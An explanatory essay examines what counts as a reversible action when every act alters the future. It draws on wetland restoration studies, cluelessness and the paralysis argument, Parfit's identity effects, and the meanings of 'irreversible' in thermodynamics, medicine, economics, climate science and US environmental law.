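# What counts as a reversible action when every act alters the future

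## Why are people told to prefer reversible actions?

A reversible action, in the ordinary sense, is one that somebody can later undo. People who must decide without knowing how things will turn out are often told to prefer such actions. Suppose a district council owns a marsh. It can drain the marsh this year and rent the land to farmers, or leave it alone for ten years and decide then. The councillors know roughly what the land would earn under crops, but much less about how much floodwater the marsh holds back, which species depend on it, or how much carbon lies in its peat. If they wait and regret it, they have lost ten years of rent but can still drain the marsh, whereas a drained marsh may not recover even if they block the ditches and let the water return.

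Good evidence supports that last worry. Kreyling, Tanneberger and colleagues (2021), in *Rewetting does not return drained fen peatlands to their old selves*, compared 320 rewetted fens (peatlands fed by groundwater or surface water as well as rain) with 243 near-natural ones across temperate Europe. Tall reeds and grasses had often taken over the rewetted sites, and 63% of those sites had vegetation outside the normal range for the near-natural fens. Some sites resembled undrained fens soon after rewetting, but the rest showed no general trend in that direction over about three decades.

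So the usual advice to the council is to wait. Put generally: when you do not know which option is best, and one option leaves you able to switch later while the other does not, favour the one that leaves you able to switch. The appeal is that people can then correct their mistakes. A council that waits does not have to be right the first time. Repair also tends to cost more than restraint, even where it works. The Global Wetland Outlook's *Key Messages* put the price of restoring wetlands at anything from $1,000 to over $70,000 per hectare per year, far above the price of conserving them, and the world has lost more than 400 million hectares since 1970. (Waiting has a price too, in this case the rent, and the advice as stated gives no hint of how much rent is too much.)

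The best-known official version of this idea is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments proclaimed in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The principle was motivated partly by regret that regulators had often waited for proof of harm, as they did with asbestos and lung disease. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that by the time proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A careful government facing a pollutant that is already in the air therefore acts early, to avoid the same kind of outcome that the careful council tries to avoid by waiting. The declaration does not define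 "irreversible", and lawyers, scientists and economists have attached different meanings to the word.

Philosophers who write about the far future give the advice on a much larger scale. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill compares the state of the world to molten glass, which people can shape only until it sets. In a review titled *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein explains the advice by saying that nobody alive today knows what future people will want or value, and that those people will probably judge such matters better than the present generation does. In an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill draws a comparison with a teenager who has no career in mind but can still see the point of a good education.

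*How to Make the Future Better* (MacAskill, 2025) makes some concrete proposals, such as delaying the settlement of space and the large-scale extraction of its resources, and writing major new laws and institutions so that they lapse unless renewed. One precedent is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began under interim agreements, opened talks on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. The proposals have had little testing, and MacAskill expects many of the ideas on the list to turn out misguided or even harmful. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) suggests that a society unsure how to improve the far future could pay for research on the question, or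 put money into a fund for later governments to spend when they know more. People now argue in the same terms about whether to pause the development of more capable AI models, how early to pass laws on AI, and whether companies should release their models for anyone to copy.

### Five terms

All this advice belongs to *consequences-based choice*, which means choosing between acts by comparing the value of their consequences. A council chooses this way if it drains its marsh because it expects the crops to be worth more than the birds and the flood protection. Choosing this way doesn't require believing that only consequences matter. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that any plausible moral theory gives them some weight. She also insists that they include every effect of the act, however far away or far in the future. Since nobody can foresee all of these effects,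 people who choose by consequences usually compare expected values. An act's expected value is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

*Option value* is the extra worth of being able to make a choice later instead of having it fixed now. A council that leaves its marsh alone for ten years can then keep it if surveys find something precious, or drain it if they don't, while a council that vows today to preserve the marsh for ever can only keep it. Both have the same marsh for those ten years, but the first is better placed if there is a real chance that the surveys will favour draining. Keeping an option open therefore differs from conservation, although the two often look alike. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to weighing the costs and benefits of environmental policy, uses the term for the value of the information people gain by delaying an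 irreversible commitment. Delay has this value only if there is something to learn, a condition in the chapter that popular versions of the advice tend to leave out.

*Lock-in* is a condition in which a feature of the world has become very hard or impossible to change. If the council drains the marsh and a town of thirty thousand people grows up on the site, no later council will flood it again. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill objects that the word suggests there is no way out, when in some of the most worrying cases the people in power could change course but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain after it. On that definition, lock-in differs from the ordinary way earlier events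 shape later ones only in how many possibilities it rules out.

A *baseline* is the state or course of events with which we compare the result of an act. A rewetted fen loses less carbon than the drained field it replaced, but its plants may differ greatly from those of a fen that was never drained. Whether the restoration worked therefore depends on the baseline. Without one, it can be hard to tell which direction of change counts as recovery. *Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning*, a synthesis of 66 studies, found more photosynthesis in degraded streams than in the reference streams, so a rise in plant and algal production could be a sign of damage rather than health.

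*Cluelessness* means having no adequate ground for judging which of two acts has the better total consequences. In Greaves's example, someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children are conceived that day and everything those children go on to do. The good of one safe crossing is tiny compared with these effects. Greaves thinks the helper can still decide, because the hidden effects make no difference to the expected values when there is no more reason to expect them to favour helping than walking on. Greaves thinks the serious cases are those where we can't treat the hidden effects as evenly balanced in this way.

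### Three difficulties

Taken literally, the advice to prefer actions one can undo rules out every option, including doing nothing. If a pause at the kerb changes the course of history, so does draining a marsh or leaving it alone. If the marsh is left, the farmers who would have rented the land go elsewhere and meet other people, and the council has less money to spend. Draining it ten years later cannot bring back the decade that would have happened otherwise. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) makes the same point without relying on the butterfly effect or chance meetings, arguing that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way.

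Failing to act can be irreversible too. OECD economists describe the case for delaying controls on greenhouse gases until the science improves, which would avoid spending money on measures that later turn out to be unnecessary. But they add that warming and its damage may grow during the delay. Since neither the money nor the earlier climate can be recovered, a government told only to "choose the reversible option" would not know which one that was. Anyone who wants to keep the advice has to explain what undoing an act could mean when every act, and every failure to act, has permanent effects.

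Suppose someone does explain it by saying that only certain features of the world have to come back. Those features come back at very different speeds. *Structural and Functional Loss in Restored Wetland Ecosystems* (Moreno-Mateos, Power and colleagues, 2012) pooled 124 studies covering 621 restored or newly created wetlands and 556 reference wetlands. Water levels and flooding patterns appeared to recover at once. Vertebrates took up to five years to match the reference sites, invertebrates such as snails and insects five to ten, and plants about thirty on average. Soils were slower still. After twenty years they stored only about half as much carbon as the reference soils, and after fifty to a hundred years the wetlands' chemical and nutrient functions were at 74% of the reference level. That last figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from just seven wetlands. The thirty-year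 average for plants also combines many kinds of wetland, and it fits poorly with the European fens, where Kreyling and colleagues found so little movement.

Whether draining a marsh is reversible depends on what has to recover and how long people can wait. A birdwatcher who can wait five years might say it is, while someone accounting for carbon would say it isn't, or not within a lifetime. It also depends on climate and budget. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues found much slower recovery in cold climates than in warm ones, and restoration costs vary seventyfold. Who has the power to undo the draining matters too. The council can block its own ditches, but a village downstream that floods every winter because the marsh has gone can only ask the council to do so.

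*Restoration of Ailing Wetlands* distinguishes three kinds of ecosystem. Some decline and recover gradually. Some change abruptly at a threshold and change back when the pressure eases. Others also change abruptly, but recover only after people have pushed conditions back well past the point where the trouble began. A council might not learn which kind of marsh it has until after draining it. OECD economists treat clearing a forest as completely irreversible to keep their model simple, but concede that in practice there are "many gradations of irreversibility". If so, following the advice to "prefer the reversible option" requires a way to compare the gradations and a way to decide whose comparison counts.

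The remaining difficulty is that a preference for what people can undo may really be a preference for what already exists. The cautious option is often the one that keeps things as they are, as in the council's case. Some versions of the precautionary idea come close to making that preference a rule. In 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at the Wingspread Conference agreed on a statement that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it alongside the Rio wording. Under the Wingspread statement, people who want change have to make their case, while people content with present arrangements mostly do not, although it also calls for an examination of the alternatives, including taking no action.

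Suppose instead that an earlier council had drained the marsh a century ago, families had farmed the land ever since, and the present council proposed to flood it. The farmers could then use the argument that used to protect the marsh. They could say that flooding would destroy something nobody could easily put back, so the council should leave the land alone for ten years and see. The choice would still be between wet land and dry land, but the advice would now favour dry land because the starting point is different. That may be right, since flooding the fields would not recreate the old marsh. But the farmers, and the conservationists before them, may just have been attached to what they had. Philosophers check for that kind of bias with the reversal test, which involves asking whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad.

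Leaving the fields alone would change them too. Drained peat keeps decomposing and the ground keeps sinking. Drained peatlands produce about 5% of human greenhouse gas emissions, according to figures that Kreyling and colleagues cite.

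## If every act changes who will exist, can anything be undone?

A woman who drives to the supermarket to buy milk probably changes who will live in her city two centuries from now, even if her car is back outside her house half an hour later. This is an *identity effect*, a change in who comes to exist caused by a small change in the timing of events.

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, an extract from *Reasons and Persons*, claims that a person would never have existed if their parents had not conceived them when they did. Each person grows from one egg and one of millions of sperm, and conception even a few seconds earlier or later would almost certainly have involved a different sperm. Some people might say that a child from the same egg would still have been the same person. Parfit avoids that dispute by allowing a margin of a month, after which the egg would be different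 too.

The woman's car delays other people. A cyclist waits for her to pass, and a man driving home behind her just misses a green light. They do everything else that evening slightly later than they would have, and a few of the people she delays may conceive a child that night. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) put the number of competing sperm at about 200 million and think a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg.

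Published estimates of how much disruption it takes to change one conception differ by a factor of almost a hundred. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, the write-up of a podcast interview, assume a life of 30,000 days and about two children per person, and conclude that disturbing 7,500 days is enough. In the interview, MacAskill says 70,000 days, and the working paper gives 700,000. The two larger figures look like slips, because both are based on one child per lifetime, and even 70,000 days is more than 190 years. Dividing 30,000 days by two children gives one conception for every 15,000 days. Delaying 2,000 people therefore gives the woman about a one in eight chance of changing a conception that same day. Their later days will also run slightly differently, and after about a week the expected number of changed conceptions reaches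 one.

Then the new child grows up, holds up other people in traffic, takes a job that someone else would have had, and perhaps marries someone who would have married another person. These effects change which other children are conceived and who dies young. According to figures MacAskill and Mogensen cite, the average American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand kill someone, which comes to roughly one fatal accident per hundred motorists. Once the trip for milk has replaced a hundred motorists with a hundred others, it has on average caused one fatal accident and prevented another.

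Parfit thought it plausible that one or two centuries after a community chose between two policies, nobody living in it would have been born if it had chosen the other. He asks how many people alive today could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Parfit was thinking of social and economic policies, which affect the details of many lives from the start, but Wiblin and Harris give about the same period for a single drive to the cinema. That period is a guess, because nobody has measured how fast the effects of one drive spread, but a slower spread would only postpone the result.

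Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes a story on a longer scale from James Lenman's "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). A century before the birth of Jesus, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman called Angie. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Shiller points out that Angie need not be unusual. A family tree traced back that far has vastly more places than there were people alive, so the same people must each fill many places. Most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century would have had Hitler among them.

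### Staying in, and driving back

None of this gives the woman a reason to stay at home. If she stays, the man who would have been behind her catches the green light and different children are born in the city, and they too will cause some accidents and prevent others. She cannot avoid affecting who will exist, because each of her options leads to different people being born.

Nor can she take the trip back. Suppose she finds that there was milk in the fridge all along, returns the new carton and gets a refund. The shop has its milk and she has her money, but the second trip has delayed another couple of thousand people. Turning round at the first junction wouldn't have worked either. The people she had already held up would still be running a few seconds late, and her turn would hold up some more. To restore the original future she would have to put every one of them back where they would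 have been, to within a fraction of a second, before any of them conceived a child. (Physicists have their own reason for calling most processes irreversible, to do with entropy, but the argument here doesn't depend on it.)

The same is true of the council and its marsh. If an act is "reversible" only when all of history can return to the course it would have taken without the act, then waiting is no more reversible than draining the marsh.

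### Effects that balance and effects that don't

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought distant effects were small enough to ignore, and compared them to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. (Parfit also wrote of ripples in a pool, but as an image of something that keeps spreading.) Greaves rejects Smart's view because the number of changed identities rises from one generation to the next, and what one child does in a lifetime is rarely close in value to what another would have done.

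We also cannot expect the good and bad effects to cancel out. Greaves compares them to a random walk, in which each step goes up or down with equal probability. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. If 10,000 effects each add or subtract one unit of value at random, the total will end up about 80 units from zero on average, and with a million effects, about 800. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better consequences than another.

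Lenman took this kind of ignorance as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), an ethics course handout, he argues that if rightness depends on actual consequences, and almost all of those are hidden, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we can tell, the argument concludes, consequentialism is false. One reply in the handout is that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) argues on statistical grounds that we can know which patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't trace the consequences of each act.

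Greaves replies that such effects cancel out in the expected values, as they do when someone decides whether to help an old lady cross the road. Any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century has an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which *not* helping her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

Lenman objects to the principle behind this reply, which is that possibilities should get equal probability when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the principle seems to give a probability of one half that it is red, since it is either red or not. But if you list ten possible colours, it gives one tenth. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle fails and that nobody yet knows exactly how to restrict it. But science and ordinary reasoning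 need some version of it, and the two dictator stories match so exactly that Greaves thinks any sensible version would cover them.

In *complex* cluelessness, we have some reason to think that the hidden effects of one act tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the other act, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, but it is hard to estimate by how much, because the children may have children of their own and parents may choose to have fewer when more survive. Whether a larger population would be good or bad is seriously disputed. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. The arguments on the two sides differ in kind, and Greaves sees no reason to treat them as evenly balanced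 just because the dispute is unresolved.

The advice to wait because draining is hard to undo is sound only if the hidden effects of draining are of the simple kind. Otherwise those effects might favour draining strongly enough to outweigh everything the council can foresee. The advice therefore depends on how far the symmetry extends. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

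The trip for milk gives that view some support. An extra car on the road tends to delay other people, burns petrol and slightly raises the risk of a crash, so driving and staying in are not perfectly symmetric. Greaves's answer is to count any effect with a clear tendency as foreseeable and weigh it in the usual way. That leaves only exact timing, and it is hard to think of a reason to expect that leaving the house at 6.01 rather than 6.00 would lead to worse people being born. The symmetry claim therefore seems right for a delay of a few seconds.

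It is much less convincing for the marsh, which looks like a case of complex cluelessness because there are tendencies on both sides. The advice to wait relies on the tendency of councils that have done their surveys to choose better than councils that haven't. But the rent might pay for a clinic, and ten years of delay might give a developer time to gather support for something worse than farming. Farmland might also help the district to grow, which leads back to the dispute about population.

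Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Suppose some of the council's estimates favour waiting and others favour draining. A liberal rule would permit both options because neither is worse on every estimate, while a restrictive rule would permit neither because each is worse on at least one. Neither rule favours waiting over draining, and both require the council to be able to list the possible outcomes.

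### Is doing nothing the safe choice?

Many people think it is worse to do harm than to let it happen. On that view, doing nothing might seem safer than acting, even if its effects are just as large. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that, if this view is right, people should do very little.

They start with a pair of magic dice in a sealed box. Whoever shakes the box gets a dollar. If the dice come up below their average total, someone's life is saved. If not, someone dies. They expect people who believe in a strict duty not to do harm to refuse the dollar, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. But the woman who drives to the supermarket is in much the same position, since she will cause some early deaths and prevent others, and she gets only a carton of milk.

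The argument needs two principles: that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it, and that they are also stronger than the reasons to provide an equal benefit. The woman has no more reason to expect some unpredictable future death if she drives than if she sits still, but she will have done the harm if she drives and only allowed it if she sits still. An unpredictable benefit doesn't make up for this, because producing a benefit is at most slightly better than allowing one to happen. Added up over every hidden effect in the coming centuries, the reasons for sitting still outweigh anything she could foreseeably achieve by going out. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the result to *sallekhana*, the Jain practice of sitting motionless until one starves to death. They consider it absurd and conclude that people who hold both principles must revise their view.

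One reply, which Lenman's work suggests, is that effects nobody could foresee have no bearing on whether an act is right. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that there is no good cutoff for how improbable an effect must be before we can ignore it. If a button's chance of killing one person is just low enough to ignore, you can't go on ignoring it once you learn that the button would kill a million people with the same probability.

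Another reply is that the woman doesn't *do* the harm, because other people's free choices come in between. MacAskill and Mogensen counter with the example of an arms trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator. The dictator does the killing and could have bought the weapons elsewhere, but the trader should still refuse the sale. However, the trader knows what the weapons are for, which weakens the comparison. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a forum post, uses this difference to argue that we may blame an arms trader, but we don't even consider blaming every supply chain that made some murder possible. It adds that the kind of causation that matters for blame is narrower than the kind that links a shopping trip to a crash a century later.

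A further reply appeals to what everyone could accept in advance. Before the woman sets out, her trip is no more likely to harm any given person than to help them, and she gets her milk, so nobody has grounds to object. In the working paper, MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Such an ambulance might give everyone in town a better chance of survival, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong to use it. Yet a few months later, according to notes by Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill was most optimistic about this reply. They add that it would bring people much closer to consequentialism than they might expect.

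The most important objection for reversibility is that staying still might not count as merely allowing things to happen. Suppose an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay still, it seems wrong to say you only let them die. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who invented the case, proposed that you make something happen when explaining it requires a fact about your behaviour that rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Staying perfectly still rules out nearly all of them. On that account, someone who stays still brings about the particular history that follows, just as a driver does.

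MacAskill and Mogensen reply that you could bring about a whole history in this sense without bringing about any single event in it, since each event might also have followed from most of the other things you could have done. They add that many philosophers reject Bennett's account because of what it implies about keeping still. But they admit to being "not totally confident" that the argument favours immobility. Their own suggestion, which few people who wanted a moderate morality will welcome, is that people can escape paralysis by devoting their lives to improving the very long-term future, so that their acts have large expected benefits to set against the hidden harms.

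In this argument, the woman only reduces her share of the blame by staying in. The expected number of road deaths is the same whether she drives or not, and so is the number of lives irreversibly changed. A private person might reasonably care about blame, but it's less clear that a council should when it controls the land and knows that people downstream will live with whatever it decides, including a decision to do nothing.

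### Choosing what has to come back

If no act leaves the whole of history recoverable, people who want to keep the advice have to apply it to particular features of the world, such as whether a species still lives in a valley, whether a law is in force, or how many nuclear warheads a country has. Such features can return even though the whole of history can't. If a parliament repeals a law and a later one passes it again, the law is back, although many of the people it governs would not exist if the first parliament had kept it. So an act is *reversible in a given respect* when a named agent can restore a named feature, within a stated time and at a stated cost, relative to a stated baseline.

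Parfit similarly thinks that we can usually ignore how our choices affect who will exist, because we can't predict those effects. We can reason morally as if the same people would live either way. That doesn't work for large policies with predictable results. Parfit imagines a community that uses up its resources and lives slightly better for two centuries, after which people are much worse off than those who would have lived if it had conserved those resources. These later people would not have existed without the policy, so if their lives are worth living, it was not worse for any of them. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem. When the same number of people would live either way, he suggests comparing how well off they would be, regardless of who they are.

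Quality of life, understood in this way, can fall and recover while the whole population changes. But if a later generation restored it by rebuilding the community's resources, that would do nothing for the people who lived while it was low.

Shiller gives a reason to think that broad features of society are less fragile than the list of who exists. The argument assumes that some events are truly random, so each act leaves open a huge number of possible futures. Suppose one coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. If someone makes a hundred tosses, starting with either coin and switching whenever the result goes against the bias of the coin in use, the last toss will match the first coin's bias just under 51% of the time. The choice of starting coin therefore has almost no effect on the last toss. Shiller thinks that everyday acts are like that choice. Sparing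 Angie made Hitler's birth possible, but it may hardly have changed the probability that the twentieth century would produce some genocidal dictator.

The argument fails if there is no real chance in nature. It also covers only routine acts, and Shiller accepts that some special acts have lasting effects of a predictable kind. Draining a marsh probably has such effects, at least on the marsh. The trip for milk and the draining both change who will exist, but only the draining leaves the district without its marsh.

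To get this result, Shiller has to decide which features count, and includes political systems and genocides but not the division of farmland, the usual gauge of railway tracks or the slogans of soft-drink companies. That seems sensible for a paper about the broad course of history, but a farmer or a railway engineer would draw up a different list, and there is no neutral way to settle which list is right. As with the book covers, the answer depends on how finely the categories are divided. Draining the marsh counts as easy to undo if the council asks only whether the district has some wetland, but it may be impossible to undo if the council asks about these plants growing in this peat.

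People who want a project to go ahead therefore have a reason to describe what is at stake in broad terms, while their opponents have a reason to go into detail, and both can do so honestly. The body that wants to act often chooses the description, while the village downstream can only object. Whoever chooses also leaves things out. A government that promises to be able to rebuild its stock of warheads after dismantling them leaves out the people who know how to make them and what its neighbours will do in the meantime. It can safely leave out which children will be born, since nobody can say whether those effects will be good or bad on balance, but that doesn't justify leaving out the neighbours, because there are reasons to expect them to respond.

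## What do law, science and economics mean by "irreversible"?

Suppose a timber company buys a thousand hectares of old beech forest above a village and fells all of it in one winter. If people then leave the hillside alone, it will have a closed canopy again in about 80 years and large hollow trunks in about 250. A beetle that lived only in the old trunks is now extinct. The villagers have lost their source of firewood and the place where they held their weddings. Lawyers, scientists and economists would give different answers about whether the company did something irreversible, partly because they mean different things by the word.

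In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". For each sense, Manson asks what sort of thing it applies to and whether it only describes that thing or partly evaluates it.

In thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, a process is irreversible if nothing could return both the object and its surroundings to their starting state. Physicists have more than one version of this idea, as the title of Uffink's *Three Concepts of Irreversibility and Three Versions of the Second Law* indicates. Max Planck thought the second law expressed the irreversibility of all natural processes. On that view, felling a beech and growing one are both irreversible. This sense is purely descriptive, and it can't help anyone decide whether to fell the forest, because it applies equally to leaving the forest alone.

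Doctors call damage irreversible when the patient won't recover from it. This is partly a value judgment, because what counts as recovery depends on an idea of health. The same sense extends easily to the hillside if we think of it as injured. But it isn't always clear which treatments count. Cole argues in *The reversibility of death* that medical definitions of death are ambiguous when they require an "irreversible" loss of function. The word could mean that no doctor can restore the function with today's techniques, or that nobody ever could. Doctors can often be sure of the first but rarely of the second. The same ambiguity applies to the beetle if there is any chance that somebody will one day recreate it from preserved DNA.

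Economists usually call an investment irreversible to the extent that its cost is sunk, meaning that the investor can't get it back. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives advertising as an example of a sunk cost, and bonds and bank accounts as examples of reversible investments. Vans and office computers fall in between because they resell for less than they cost. In this sense, the timber company's irreversible act may have been building the road to the forest, since it can sell its saws but not the road. Protecting forests can also involve sunk costs, for instance if a new law requires the company to replace its machinery.

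### Losing a choice and losing a thing

Sunstein remarks that any loss is irreversible because time runs one way. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, he notes, but it can't go back and use the land differently in May. This is partly a point about description, since any act is irreversible if you describe it narrowly enough. Environmentalists mean something more specific, and Sunstein thinks there are two good ways to understand what they mean.

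An irreversible act can deprive people of two things. The first is flexibility, and with it option value. Once the owner of a beech wood has felled it, he can no longer choose whether to keep it. Sunstein builds a precautionary principle on the idea that such flexibility is worth paying for. The second is something unique, such as a particular forest, which people don't value on the same scale as money or other forests. An artificial watercourse might carry as much water as the wild river it replaced and still not make up for the river's loss. Sunstein adds that unique things aren't infinitely valuable, since even people who love a beach will pay only so much to protect it.

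Either loss can happen without the other. If the company gave the village a mature plantation of the same size, the villagers would again have trees to keep or sell, but they would still have lost the place where they held their weddings. If the owner of an ordinary plantation signs a binding contract to sell all its timber for the next century, the owner gives up a great deal of flexibility, but nothing unique disappears. Sunstein thinks climate change is better understood as a loss of flexibility, and extinction as a loss of something unique.

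An irreversible loss needn't be serious. Sunstein gives the examples of wisdom teeth and very small forests with no wildlife. In a talk abstract, *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) points out that filling in a local pond might be just as irreversible as losing the Great Barrier Reef, though it worries people much less. The difference must lie in what later generations will have reason to value, and Spiekermann thinks theories of what we owe them don't address this enough. Sometimes people want irreversibility. *Latin American Approaches to Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2024) describes it as an accepted principle of disarmament under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a country gives up its warheads, its neighbours want it to be unable to build them again.

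### How long is too long?

Environmental scientists often use the word "irreversible" but rarely define it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, searched three databases for scientific articles on environmental change caused by people and read 996 of them in full. Irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part in the argument or results of 91 articles, and 68 of those (about three quarters) gave no definition. Another 319 used the words only in passing, often as part of a warning.

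These figures may overstate the confusion. More than half of the 91 articles gave a timescale in decades, centuries or millennia, and specialists may share a definition without writing it down. The review also left out books, articles in languages other than English, and research that treats a society and its ecosystem as one system. But outsiders who read that a change is "irreversible" will often have to guess what the researchers meant.

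Buhr and colleagues found two main uses of "irreversible". In the relative use, a change is irreversible on a timescale that matters to people, although it might reverse over a longer one. In the categorical use, it can never be reversed. The loss of the beech canopy is irreversible in the relative sense, since it will last 80 years, and the loss of the beetle is irreversible in the categorical sense. The boundary isn't entirely firm. The review lists extinction as categorical, but also mentions the claim that new techniques could bring extinct species back. It also lists heavy water pollution, which is a strange choice because people have cleaned up some very dirty rivers.

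The best-known relative definitions come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The glossary of its fifth assessment report, which Buhr and colleagues quote, defines a change as irreversible on a given timescale if natural processes would take substantially longer to restore the system than the system took to reach its disturbed state. According to The World's *The climate word of the day is ‘irreversible’* (2014), the report concluded that most aspects of climate change caused by carbon dioxide are irreversible because the gas stays in the air for so long.

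This definition has an odd result for the forest. The company felled it in one winter and the canopy needs 80 years to grow back, so the felling was irreversible. If the company had instead cleared the forest strip by strip over a century, keeping every strip bare, the villagers would be left with the same hillside and the canopy would still need 80 years. But the clearance would count as reversible because it happened slowly.

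The sixth assessment report's glossary avoids this by comparing the recovery time with "the time scale of interest". However fast the company worked, the canopy is irreversibly lost for someone planning thirty years ahead, but not for someone thinking about the next thousand years. Both glossaries count only recovery through natural processes. That makes sense for a body describing how the climate responds to emissions, but it means replanting the hillside wouldn't change the answer.

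Some scientists use "irreversible" for changes that people could undo with enough effort. One definition in the review, from Lenton (2014), covers systems that don't recover as soon as the pressure on them eases. Suppose the beeches stop growing back once the number of deer on the hillside passes fifty, and start again only when it falls below ten. Reducing the herd from sixty to forty wouldn't bring the beeches back, so the loss would be irreversible in this sense, even though hunters could reverse it by reducing the herd to below ten. Rosier and colleagues (2021), whom the review also quotes, use the word the same way, so they need another term, "permanently irreversible", for changes that can't be undone.

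According to Buhr and colleagues, two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. On a relative definition, a longer horizon makes *more* changes count as reversible, even though people usually bring up the distant future as a reason to be more careful. The loss of the hollow trunks is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the ethical one, because they come back centuries before it ends. Eight or ten generations still live without them. Judging reversibility over such long periods also leaves out whatever dies out in the meantime, as when someone calls the melting of an ice sheet reversible because the ice could return over geological time.

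### What American law requires

Now suppose the beeches stand on federal land in the United States, and a government agency wants to sell the timber. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, an agency must prepare a detailed statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Act's original wording, reproduced in *National Environmental Policy Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), requires the statement to cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the action would involve. The agency must also consult other agencies and publish the statement and their comments.

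The phrase is about using up resources. Felled timber is a committed resource whether or not anyone is harmed, and so is the fuel in the lorries that take it away. Congress has since narrowed the requirement, and Mondaq's *NEPA amendments aim to streamline environmental review* explains that agencies now need to identify only commitments of *Federal* resources. If the forest were private and the agency was only licensing a road through it, the agency would presumably not have to list the trees. Its statement would still have to cover their loss, because the current text, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) reproduces, requires agencies to describe the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of what they propose.

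The act regulates only procedure, so an agency that has described the loss of a forest may still fell it. The act therefore mainly affects timing. Sunstein reports that courts have insisted that agencies prepare the statement before they make irretrievable commitments, while it can still change the decision.

When an agency skips this step, opponents can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop work. Some appeals courts used to presume that the environment would then suffer irreparable damage. They made an exception when the injunction would itself do such damage, such as by closing a logging road that foresters needed to remove diseased trees before the infection spread. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides. But it also said that environmental injury is often permanent and that money can seldom make up for it, so when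 such injury is likely, the balance will usually favour an injunction.

Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued in a 1989 case about a pristine area that the National Environmental Policy Act is meant to prevent officials from making up their minds before they have seen a project's likely effects. Once they have started building they become reluctant to stop, and Breyer mentioned a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". If an agency has already paid for a road to a stand of beeches, a report on a beetle that lives there will probably arrive too late to save the beetle. The decision is already hard to reverse, even though every tree is still standing. Breyer's reading of the law is the most useful one for anyone giving advice about reversible actions, because a project can become hard to stop long before it does any damage.

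### Irreversible for whom?

The villagers and the company could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the felling was reversible. Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, argue that a change is always reversible or irreversible *for* somebody. On their definition, it is irreversible for a given party if it meets three conditions. Its effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer, the party doesn't have the means to undo them and can't get them, and something has gone that the party has reason to think nothing could replace. (The last condition also covers the creation of something with no equivalent, such as nuclear waste.)

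Pols and Romijn give the example of 99-year leases on farmland that Tanzania's government has granted to foreign investors. Such a lease may be reversible for the country, but the farmers who used the land will be dead before it ends. Similarly, a citizen can't undo a new law, but the government that passed it can. Pols and Romijn call a change locally irreversible when some group can't undo it but humanity as a whole could, and universally irreversible when nobody could. They count large-scale deforestation as locally irreversible.

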